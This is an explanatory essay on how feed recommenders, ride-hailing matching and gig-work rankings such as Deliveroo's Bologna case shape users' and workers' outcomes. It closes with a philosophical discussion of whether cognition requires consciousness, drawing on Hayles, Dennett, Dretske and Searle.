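Many people deliberate over the design of such a system. Somebody at X decided to give conversation between acquaintances a higher weight, and JOPR reports that the published code documents the whole change. Lawyers presumably had a say in a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations before Brazil's 2026 elections, since a comment above it quotes the statute. Other choices are commercial. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four.

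These people don't decide the order of any one person's feed. The engineer who sets the reply weight at 5 can't tell from that number whether a particular user will see the holiday photo or the cyclists at breakfast. She also can't predict the overall effect with much confidence. Narayanan warns that doubling a subscriber's score may not double the number of people who see the tweet, because the outcome depends on how users respond and how the system then learns from their responses.

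Platforms test a new weight in a recommender by running A/B tests. They give a random sample of users the new weight, keep the old one for the others, and compare the two groups. This is a good way to find out how the change affects whatever the platform measures. If it measures time spent on the app, people still have to judge whether more time is an improvement.

### When the user acts on impulse

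*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines that judgement with a mathematical model. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather he took it away. His mistake is to treat what she does as a guide to what she wants. To isolate this mistake, the model assumes a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but has only their behaviour as evidence of what they want.

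The user in the model has a reflective side and an impulsive side, which the researchers call system 2 and system 1. While she is still interested, each item has an average value *v* to her reflective side. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*; otherwise she gets nothing more from the session. If she stays for another item, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. But with probability *p*, an item triggers her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness".

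A session thus has a part that she wants, with an average length of 1/(1 − *q*) items, and a part that merely happens to her, with an average length of *p*/(1 − *p*). On average:

- length of session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Take *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, and compare four kinds of content:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average length | Average benefit |
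|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 items | 0 |

If a platform tried the second and third kinds in an A/B test, sessions would grow from 10 items to 14 with each. Session length therefore can't show whether the user is better off or has lost most of what she came for. If the platform continues to raise *p*, sessions get longer until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user stops coming, because she can estimate what a visit will do to her on average. The model thus reproduces the familiar pattern of a very heavy user suddenly deleting her account.

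Moreishness isn't always bad. If hooking content is also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5. It then falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.9, which is also where sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items. More engagement therefore means more benefit only up to *p* = 0.5, and a platform that looks only at engagement can't tell whether it has passed that point.

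The model shows what could happen but is not evidence of how often it does. It also treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, which is questionable, since someone who planned to read about pensions and watched football instead may be judging her evening too harshly. But it describes precisely how a long session can happen without either the program or the user deliberating. The program selects the next video by multiplying and adding numbers. The user is conscious throughout, like the driver who brakes without deliberating, but she watches the video because it has already begun.

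### Asking users about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feeds depart from people's considered preferences by asking 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company published its code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the recommender would have shown each participant and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, which made it hard to tell which feed a tweet came from.

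The recommender's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The recommender's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and participants felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17. Earlier studies of angry tweets and engagement did not hold constant whom the user follows, but these comparisons do.

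When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the recommender's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06, but they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets, by 0.18. Both differences are modest. The results fit the inconsistent-preferences model better for political tweets than for the feed as a whole.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users generally. Participants also judged about twenty tweets one after another, which is more reflective than scrolling. That helps to measure considered preferences, but the reported feelings may differ from those in ordinary use. The study measured feelings at only one moment, so it doesn't show whether they last.

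A newer study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues had a similar result. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers compared each user's answers with the values expressed in their recommended feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them, which the researchers attribute to people engaging more with what they disagree with. The article doesn't give the size of the difference, and a user may still want to know about a post that conflicts with their values.

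It is less clear whether any of this changes people's politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 study of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking during an election campaign. In that study, Guess and colleagues measured users' general hostility to the other party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect of the algorithms. The two results are compatible, because a tweet can briefly annoy a reader without changing her general opinion of the other party.

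A more basic difficulty is that these experiments change the feeds of only some users. If ranking by engagement leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in the chronological feeds used for comparison, so the experiment would miss that effect even if it were large. A null result is therefore decent evidence that one person won't become less partisan by switching her feed for three months, but little evidence of what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

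### The case for engagement

Platforms have reasons to rely on engagement besides selling advertisements. Twitter's engineers wrote on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning toolkit, that users were more satisfied with ranked timelines according to both the company's metrics and its surveys, and that they had more conversations and came back more often. Twitter was reporting on its own product and published no figures, but Milli and colleagues independently found a small overall preference in the same direction.

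Behaviour also reveals tastes that people would struggle to describe. Few users could list the topics of the last fifty posts they enjoyed, and fewer would fill in a form about each. Users also deliberately choose some of the content that critics blame on recommenders. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had earlier suspected the site's recommendations of leading viewers there step by step.

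Ranking by considered preferences can filter out the other political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. So impulse only partly explains the angry feed. Many people, when asked to think about it, still want to read criticism of their opponents but not of their own side. The researchers caution that the twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, may have included few civil ones from the other side.

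The evidence suggests that engagement is a tolerable guide to what people value overall but a poor one for politics, where the posts that provoke replies are often ones people say they could do without.

### Can users correct the ranking?

The bluntest control users have is to stop using the recommender. X offers a feed of followed accounts alongside the recommended feed, which opens by default. But Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts they have come across in their recommended feed, so over the years the recommender's choices affect the other feed too.

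Users can also tell the system that a post does not interest them. Narayanan found that the 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, and he concluded that spending a little time giving such feedback would improve one's feed, though he would have preferred more explicit and intuitive controls. The feedback works indirectly, as one more training signal from which the network estimates what else the user might reject. JOPR reports that X may reuse scored posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes right after giving feedback can get a feed from the same pool with the old scores.

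The main weakness of such controls is that platforms rarely receive the information. Milli and colleagues note that survey answers and taps on "do not recommend" buttons are scarce compared with ordinary engagement, so engagement still dominates ranking. X's code reserves position 12 in the feed for an occasional survey. Researchers have proposed ways to make more use of the few answers available, such as counting passive behaviour only where it agrees with and predicts what users say they want. Another proposal is to judge recommendations by whether people later return to the platform. This avoids rewarding long sessions for their own sake, though people can also return out of habit.

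Outside tools can give users more say over what they see. Epstein and colleagues built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a user has stated, though they acknowledge that it could simply echo the user's tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that even an extension built with good intentions would make the same mistake as the platform if it learned only from a user's past activity.

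In August 2026 X also introduced a page where some users can see whether labels on their accounts or posts might be limiting their visibility. The page is a pilot for randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and post regularly. It helps users who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't show readers why a post is at the top of their feed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits, which address the system as a whole.

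Better controls would still leave some choices to the platform. Milli and colleagues tried a variant of their re-ranked feed with a rule for breaking ties. When a participant had rated two tweets equally, the one without hostility towards the other side came first. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the shift towards the participant's own side. That outcome depended on the tie-breaking rule, not just the participants' ratings, and the researchers chose the rule because they thought less hostility would be better for society.

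## How do platforms match workers with jobs and customers?

Matching is a platform's assignment of one party to another, such as a driver to a passenger. A driver can collect only one passenger at a time, whereas a recommender can show the same video to a million people. Assigning a driver to one passenger therefore changes the options for others, so the platform has to consider many people's requests together.

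### Two drivers and two passengers

Suppose two drivers are free and two passengers have asked for a ride. The table gives the minutes each driver would need to reach each passenger.

| | Passenger A | Passenger B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver 2 | 4 | 9 |

Under a simple rule, the platform sends the nearest free driver to each passenger in turn. Driver 1 goes to passenger A, which leaves driver 2 for passenger B, and the two pickups take 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. If the platform matches both requests together, it can send driver 2 to A and driver 1 to B, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7 minutes. B then waits six minutes less, and A waits two minutes more.

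Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. The platform gives each possible pair a weight for how good the match would be, then chooses the set of pairs with the largest total weight in which no driver or passenger appears more than once. If the weight in the example is 10 minus the pickup time, the joint assignment scores 6 + 7 = 13 and nearest-first scores 8 + 1 = 9. There are more than two quintillion ways to pair 20 drivers with 20 passengers, but the Hungarian method, a procedure from the 1950s, finds the best one without trying them all.

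Nobody weighed A's two minutes against B's six. A person who knew only the four pickup times would probably choose the joint assignment too, so the result is reasonable given that information. But the calculation would give the same result if A were in labour and B were going to the cinema. A taxi firm's telephone dispatcher might have heard about the labour from the caller.

### Waiting for more requests

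The platform can make the joint assignment only if it knows about both passengers before it commits a driver. According to *Dynamic Batching of Online Arrivals to Leverage Economies of Scale* (2023), early ride-hailing platforms matched each rider to the closest driver immediately. Under that rule, if A requests a ride five seconds before B, driver 1 is already on the way to A when B's request arrives.

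Platforms now collect requests for a short time and match them as a batch. The American company Lyft does this every few seconds, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) by Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, most of whom worked there. A longer interval gives the program more combinations to choose from, but riders wait longer to learn who is coming, and some will look for another way to travel. *Timing the Match* (2025) proposes a program, tested in a simulator, that learns when to match.

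Short pickups matter to drivers as well. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend more time on the way to passengers, which leaves even fewer free and makes the next pickups longer. Economists call this spiral a "wild goose chase".

### What a driver's position is worth

Lyft's weights also take account of what a driver is likely to earn after the trip. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, so the value of being free in Oakland at that hour is the average, $225. The weight of a trip is then

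Δ = *r* + (1 − *p*) × (γᵈ*V*(destination) − *V*(present position))

Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* the chance of a cancellation, *V* the value of a position and *d* the length of the trip. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later earnings count for less.

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $100 and the chance of a cancellation is 10 per cent, and ignore the discount. A $20 trip to the airport, where his location would be worth $110, has a weight of 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29. A $25 trip to a quiet suburb, where it would be worth $80, has a weight of 25 − 0.9 × 20 = 7. If he is the only driver free, the airport passenger gets the car even though the suburban passenger would pay more. The suburban passenger waits because of her destination, and she is unlikely to find that out.

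After each trip, the program moves its estimate of *V* a little towards what the trip turned out to be worth. With a learning rate of 0.1, the airport trip, worth $130 ($20 + $110), raises the estimate from $100 to $103. While a driver waits without a job, the estimate for his position falls. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when there were many riders and few drivers, the estimates rose well above the previous week's and later came back down without anyone at Lyft having to change a setting.

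The policy thus keeps changing while it is in use. The researchers admit that it is "difficult to trust an algorithm that can change itself in real time". They did not estimate the values with a deep neural network because it would not have been transparent enough for such a critical component. With the simpler method, an engineer can plot the values on a map and check, for instance, that expected earnings at night are good only in the city centre.

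Lyft introduced the system in all its markets in 2021. The Chinese company DiDi also uses learned values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that DiDi's system matches every two seconds and updates its values every ten, and that a predecessor ran in more than twenty cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes DiDi's deployed method, which has separate factors for the immediate reward, the future value and the risk that the trip will not be completed, so engineers can adjust how much each counts. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes the company's use of broadly similar learned values in its own matching.

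### Measuring the benefits

An ordinary A/B test doesn't work well for matching. If Lyft had used the new algorithm for half its riders, both halves would have shared drivers, so any improvement in the drivers' locations would have helped both. Lyft instead switched the algorithm on and off for everyone in a region, in time slots assigned partly at random.

With the new algorithm on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent. Riders cancelled 3 per cent less often, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated that drivers could serve millions more riders a year, bringing in over $30 million in revenue. The researchers also report shorter waits, without giving a figure, and better earning opportunities for drivers, though their table of results doesn't include drivers' hourly earnings.

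DiDi's established method has three steps. Models predict for each pair whether the driver will accept and whether either side will then cancel, a hand-written formula turns the predictions into a weight, and a matching procedure picks the best set of pairs. DiDi's newest system, described in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces all three steps with a single neural network. The network takes in the whole batch, picks one pair, removes every other pair that includes the same driver or passenger, and repeats this until no pairs are left. In the example above, choosing driver 1 for passenger B leaves only driver 2 for passenger A. The network learned which pairs to pick by training on records of completed trips.

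DiDi, where most of the researchers work, tested it for two weeks in three cities outside China. Compared with the existing system, the completion rate rose by 3.9 per cent and pickup times fell by 1.8 per cent. Drivers' income and the total value of trips each rose by about 3 per cent, which suggests that drivers earned more from extra trips, not from a larger share of each fare. The test alternated the two systems every hour. At Lyft, most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so DiDi's figures may miss slower effects, though these may matter less because DiDi's system focuses more on the current batch.

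The hand-written formula also let a manager see and change how much weight a likely cancellation had relative to a longer pickup. In GenMatch, the network learns that trade-off, so someone asking why passenger A got driver 2 no longer has a short formula to consult. The older system takes over only if the network fails or responds too late.

### From single matches to an income

Over a year, thousands of matches determine how long a driver waits and which trips he gets, even though a two-minute difference in one pickup hardly matters. A pricing system determines what each trip pays. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the combined effect of matching and pricing on Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. With help from Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers, 258 drivers used their right to a copy of their personal data.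 The records covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip.

The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. When they counted waiting for a job as working time, as a British employment tribunal did, average pay after inflation fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that definition pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance. The two measures together imply that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60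 per cent to 53 per cent, so most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits between jobs.

A matching program can save time on every pickup even as the average driver waits longer for the next one. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed a wave of new recruits for the longer waits. Uber doesn't pay drivers while they wait, so having more of them on the road costs it little, and passengers get picked up sooner.

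Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 21 earned more per hour after the change and 93 earned less. What drivers knew about good times and places was also of little use at first. A statistical model trained on one year's trips predicted pay well in 2022, failed completely in 2023, and did well again in 2024. Drivers could presumably learn the new pattern too.

Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. On some trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber had responded to earlier press reports of very high shares by saying that they were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study partly supports this, since the mean share was still 25 per cent. But Uber tended to take a larger percentage of the more expensive trips, so an average of percentages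 can hide how much it kept overall. If it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare, the average is 25 per cent, but Uber has kept £13 of £40, or 32.5 per cent. The researchers calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent from 2020–22 to 2023–24.

The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and they may have had more grievances than most. Binns and colleagues also say their study can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The changes in Uber's share are easier to attribute to the new pricing than the fall in hourly pay is.

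Drivers also wondered whether refusing a job counted against them. One said that when no offers came after he had turned down two, his instinct was to accept the next even if it didn't suit him. The study could not confirm his suspicion, but a system that predicts acceptance could give fewer offers to drivers who refuse jobs, without any rule against refusing. If a driver's past refusals lower the predicted chance that he will accept, they also lower the weight of every pair that includes him. Suspending a driver's account removes him from every batch, and some drivers have taken Uber to court in Amsterdam over suspensions.

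### The Deliveroo ranking in Bologna

Ranking can limit a worker's income before the platform matches anyone with a job. The food-delivery company Deliveroo let its Italian riders book work sessions each Monday for the following week. The 15 per cent with the best statistics could open the calendar at 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent at 3 p.m., and everyone else at 5 p.m. Later groups chose from the sessions that earlier groups had left. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified in the case that followed, estimated that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

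A rider's group depended on two indices, reliability and participation. Reliability fell if the rider booked a session and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often they were available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Prisco said that late cancellations had once cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost at least 11 hours of work a week because of the five-point drop.

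Three trade unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019, arguing that a rider who joined a strike lost future work as well as that day's pay. Deliveroo replied that booking was optional and that riders could protect their statistics by cancelling beforehand, or by logging in and refusing every order. It abolished the staggered access on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to close the case. Judge Chiara Zompì continued the case because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages. She ruled on 31 December (Tribunale di Bologna, *Ordinanza*, 2021).

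Zompì rejected Deliveroo's suggestions for how strikers could avoid the penalty. The app checked a rider's location, so a striker could log in only by going to his place of work. Cancelling in advance would have let Deliveroo replace him, which would have weakened the strike. The company also claimed that late cancellations did no harm, but its own website contradicted this, and it never explained to the court exactly how it calculated the statistics.

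Deliveroo acknowledged that the platform had no information about why a rider had missed a session, and was not meant to have any. The company called this the program's *incoscienza*, or lack of awareness, while the unions called it blindness. Zompì considered it the source of the discrimination, because the program treated riders who stayed away on a whim the same as those who were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. She classed this as indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under Italian law, discrimination need not be intentional. Deliveroo could have justified the rule by showing that it was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but it offered little beyond the claim that its riders were self-employed.

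The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and an extract in a national newspaper. An Italian law journal article, *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), calls the decision the first Italian judgment on algorithmic discrimination and probably the first in Europe. Some summaries, including IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), identify the discriminatory algorithm as "Frank". Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned deliveries and had nothing to do with the statistics.

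### Reasons that nobody recorded

As with the fly book's prices, a clerk following the same instructions as the program would have produced the same result, unless he knew why each rider was absent and was allowed to consider the reason. The program's lack of consciousness therefore doesn't explain the discrimination, although *incoscienza*, taken literally, may suggest that it does.

Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli, testified that the company considered the reason for an absence in two cases, when an accident had kept a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. A special program then simulated attendance so that the rider kept his old statistics. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo was able to correct the statistics and had deliberately chosen not to in all other cases. The software did not account for other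 reasons because people had decided in advance which ones would count.

It would have helped if Deliveroo had asked riders to give a reason for each absence, but some would have lied, just as many passengers would mark a ride "urgent" if that brought a car sooner. Asking for proof would have given the company medical details and a list of strikers, which it could misuse. The November 2020 change needed no extra data because the statistics stopped affecting when riders could book.

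If a platform keeps a penalty for missed sessions, no list of excuses will cover every good reason for missing one. A rider may have stopped to help an injured cyclist, for example. Someone has to recognise that as a good reason and have the authority to act on it. The EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human review of some platform decisions, but a reviewer who has to follow the same closed list adds little. Deliveroo's staff had a tool for restoring a rider's statistics, but the company's procedures let them use it for only two reasons.

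## Does cognition require consciousness?

Consciousness alone would not have given Deliveroo's program the reason a rider missed a session. Some philosophers nevertheless think that the lack of consciousness matters at a more basic level. They hold that a number in a computer's memory is about a rider only because people read it that way, and that the program does not know about riders as a dispatcher does. Others argue that a system can take in information, interpret it and act on it without conscious experience. Both sides can agree that cognition is the processing of information to guide behaviour, but they disagree about what makes something information for the system itself.

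### Hayles's case for nonconscious cognition

Hayles takes the second position and applies it to machines. In *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms* she distinguishes material processes, nonconscious cognition and thought. When a phone displays "searching for signal", the currents in its circuits are material processes. The exchange between the phone and a tower to check that the phone may use the network is nonconscious cognition, because its goal is a connection. Hayles reserves "thought" for conscious humans and animals, so "all thought is cognition, but not all cognition is thought".

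Much of what goes on in people also belongs in the middle category. In an interview with Damiani (2025), *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles gives the example of bringing a fork to one's mouth. She calls such processing "nonconscious" too, to distinguish it from Freud's unconscious, which consists of repressed material.

Hayles distinguishes cognition from material processes by asking whether a system adapts to changes in its environment, whether it processes information and changes its behaviour as a result, and whether its parts together do things that nobody could predict from each part alone. A swarm of insects meets these criteria, but a glacier does not, because its slide downhill follows from the forces acting on it.

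Unpredictability is a poor guide to what counts as cognition, though. A pricing program's output follows from its code and inputs as strictly as the glacier's path follows from gravity, while storms are hard to predict. In Hayles and Sampson's *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (2018), a published dialogue, the theorist Tony Sampson is willing to say that a storm changing direction over warm water makes a kind of decision without intention. Hayles wants to exclude such cases. The two fly-book programs together produced a price spiral that neither program's rule contained, but the pair was no better than either program alone at recognising an absurd price.

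Hayles's book *Unthought* (2017) defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning", as quoted in Daniel Punday's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (Electronic Book Review, 2018). Interpretation requires choice, which for Hayles means selecting among courses of action, not free will. A glacier isn't cognitive by this definition because it can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley.

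The definition is only as clear as the word "meaning". In the dialogue with Sampson, Hayles borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences, and applies it to the "if/else" command in computer programs. For example, a trading firm's risk check blocks an order if it is above the limit and otherwise sends it on. On her account, the size of the order has meaning for the program because it affects what the program does next.

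Hayles also looks beyond single machines to what she calls *cognitive assemblages*, shifting networks of people and technical systems through which information flows and in which both make selections. Her example is an airport, where controllers, pilots and computers exchange information while the passengers see little more than the runway. The sale of 240,000 shares described earlier, with its fund manager, execution algorithm, router and exchange, is also an assemblage. The concept corrects the habit of looking for a single decision-maker. But it puts a conditional command and a fund manager's judgement in the same network without distinguishing between them, so it still needs an account of what each part contributes.

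### Stricter criteria, applied to four cases

Hayles has since made her definition more demanding. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* (May 2025), she listed five requirements: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Interpretation must involve options, so that it can go wrong. She excludes devices that run solely on automatic feedback.

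The table applies these requirements to a thermostat, the program that sold futures on 6 May 2010, a recommender like Twitter's, and a person.

| | Thermostat | Selling program | Learned recommender | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Room temperature | Trading volume | Records of users' behaviour | Her surroundings and her own body |
| Interpreting | Compares with a set point | Takes 9 per cent | Estimates what this user will do with this post | Draws on anything she knows |
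| Responding flexibly | No | The amount varies, the rule does not | The same post ranks differently for different users | Can also change or drop the rule |
| Anticipating | No | No | Predicts likes, replies and so on | Yes |
| Learning | No | No | While training continues | Yes |

The selling program is in the same category as the thermostat. The main difference is that a thermostat's heating reduces the need for more heating, whereas the program's sales could lead to more sales. The recommender meets all five requirements, at least while its training continues.

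Hayles's earlier tests would have counted far more systems as cognitive. The selling program needs at least one conditional command, to stop once it has sold everything, and under the Dewey-style account that is enough for meaning. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2019), Hayles discusses "Taroko Gorge", a program by Nick Montfort that makes endless nature poems by putting randomly chosen words into fixed slots. She admits that the program does not understand the words, but she credits the computer with beliefs (that the screen will respond to its commands), desires (to fulfil the program's functions) and intentions (to execute the code). By that standard, a washing machine would believe that its drum will turn, and calling this a belief adds nothing to a description of the wiring. The 2025 requirements would exclude the poem generator because it does not learn.

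She answers the charge of admitting too much by saying that cognition comes in degrees, with simple programs at the bottom and people near the top. This is partly fair, because a bacterium may have a little cognition, just as a short person still has a height. But the five requirements don't form a single quantity as height does. A recommender may predict a stranger's likes better than any person could, while learning only from the kinds of behaviour that the platform records. Saying which abilities a system has is therefore more informative than placing it on one scale.

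Hayles sets a lower limit on what counts as cognitive, which excludes rocks and glaciers. According to its abstract, her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) extends her framework to people, other living things and only "some computational media". The introduction to Larsen's review of the book, also titled *Bacteria to AI* (2026), is therefore mistaken in calling her views "panpsychic", which would mean that mind is everywhere.

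Hayles applies her criteria loosely to language models. These models have no sense organs, so she says they sense a "conceptual environment", meaning the representations they build from their training texts. But building representations is interpretation, so a model that senses only those representations has not met sensing and interpreting as separate requirements. A recommender is a clearer case because the taps and viewing times it receives come from outside.

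### Learning without a brain

If a plant can learn, then either experience is far more widespread than most people think, or learning doesn't need it. Hayles reports several experiments by Monica Gagliano's team on whether plants can learn. One used *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed. The researchers repeatedly dropped potted plants a short distance. Folding reduces the light a plant can use, which matters more where light is scarce, and plants kept in low light stopped folding sooner. They still didn't fold their leaves when dropped after a month without disturbance.

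In another experiment, pea seedlings grew for three days in Y-shaped mazes with a light and a fan. Afterwards, the fan alone influenced which arm the trained seedlings grew into, as a bell alone made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Another researcher, Markel, could not reproduce this result. Gagliano's team replied that his lighting was different and so did not work as a reward. The evidence here is therefore stronger for habituation in plants than for learning by association.

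Bacteria show how hard it can be to separate learning from evolution. *E. coli* that encounter lactose switch on genes for digesting maltose, another sugar, before any maltose arrives. When experimenters stopped supplying maltose after lactose, the response disappeared over generations. The population had changed without any single bacterium learning anything. Hayles therefore classes the response as an adaptation and not as full cognition, though she thinks it blurs the line between the two.

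Hayles's requirement that cognition be flexible has a weakness, because nobody can say whether a response is flexible without first deciding which alternatives matter. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A frog would wipe at the spot with one leg, and when he cut off that leg, it used the other. Pflüger saw the change of leg as purposeful and concluded that the spinal cord was conscious. Hayles calls the response inflexible and therefore not cognitive. Yet she counts it as cognition when tree-frog embryos hatch early because a snake is biting their eggs, although a simple inborn rule, "hatch if shaken", might explain it.

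In *My First Book and Where It Led* (2025), Hayles now holds that all living creatures have cognitive abilities. Dodig-Crnkovic, in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, treats life as a cognitive spectrum instead of tying cognition to nervous systems. The experiments support their view that cognition doesn't require a nervous system, but they can't show that it occurs without *consciousness* unless we already know that plants feel nothing. Sampson, who follows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, suggests that plants have a kind of feeling. The leaf-folding data don't refute him, though few biologists would agree with him.

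### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett argued that people overestimate how much understanding it takes to do something well. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which has a similar shape. Gaudí had plans and reasons, whereas no termite has a plan of the mound. There are still good reasons for the mound's structure, and natural selection has favoured termites that build that way. Dennett calls this *competence without comprehension*. In his view, comprehension itself consists of many competences and comes in degrees.

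The ride-hailing programs fit this description well. In the earlier example, an engineer can give a good reason for sending driver 2 to passenger A. The matching program doesn't need to, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need to know what numbers are. Unlike termites, machines have designers who may understand what they built. But the designers of a learned system like GenMatch understand the training procedure better than the resulting policy.

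Dennett's idea concerns performance. Functionalists define a belief by what it does. It arises from perception or inference, combines with other beliefs and with desires, and leads to action. Someone who believes that it is raining, and wants to stay dry, takes an umbrella. This definition doesn't require experience, so a machine could satisfy it. The selling program does not come close because, like bordeebook's program, it could not use its one figure as a premise for anything else.

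Representational theories start from what an inner state is about. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its makers gave it the function of indicating fuel. Dretske thought that an animal's inner states could acquire such functions through learning, when a state comes to control behaviour *because* of what it indicates. If a rat's brain state reliably accompanies a tone, and learning makes that state trigger a lever press because the tone signals food, then the state represents the tone even though no one assigned it that function.

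On Dretske's theory, a learned recommender has a better claim than a thermostat to representations of its own, because training rather than an engineer determined what most of its parameters respond to. But people chose what it predicts, so it is arguable how much of its representation is its own.

### Searle's connection principle

John Searle rejected all of this for states that could never become conscious. His *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990) starts by observing that people always think of a thing in a certain way. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle calls this the *aspectual shape* of a mental state. He claims that no facts about behaviour or nerve cells fully determine it, since a person who wants water and one who wants H₂O may reach for the same glass.

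According to Searle's *connection principle*, an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, though at that moment there is nothing in her head except nerve cells and their activity. Searle argues that this can amount to a belief about Paris only because it can produce the conscious thought that Paris is in France. The reflex that moves our eyes to compensate when we turn our heads doesn't meet his condition. It works *as if* the brain calculated angles, but for Searle no unconscious reasoning about angles takes place.

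The principle conflicts with Hayles's view. According to Electronic Book Review, she describes nonconscious cognition in people as neuronal processing "inaccessible to the modes of awareness", which Searle excludes from the mind. She mostly argues against his more famous Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Hayles replies that the story makes the man no more intelligent than his book, and that real programs contain much more than the book. But Searle meant his argument to hold for any set of rules, however elaborate.

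A better reply is to challenge the step about behaviour and nerve cells. Someone who wants H₂O expects to be able to get hydrogen out of it, while someone who only wants water does not. A functionalist can use this difference in inferences to explain aspectual shape without mentioning experience. The words "in principle" are also a problem, because Searle allows that a brain injury may block a mental state from becoming conscious, so he needs a way to tell a blocked state from one that could never have become conscious. Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness raises the further question of which kind the principle requires.

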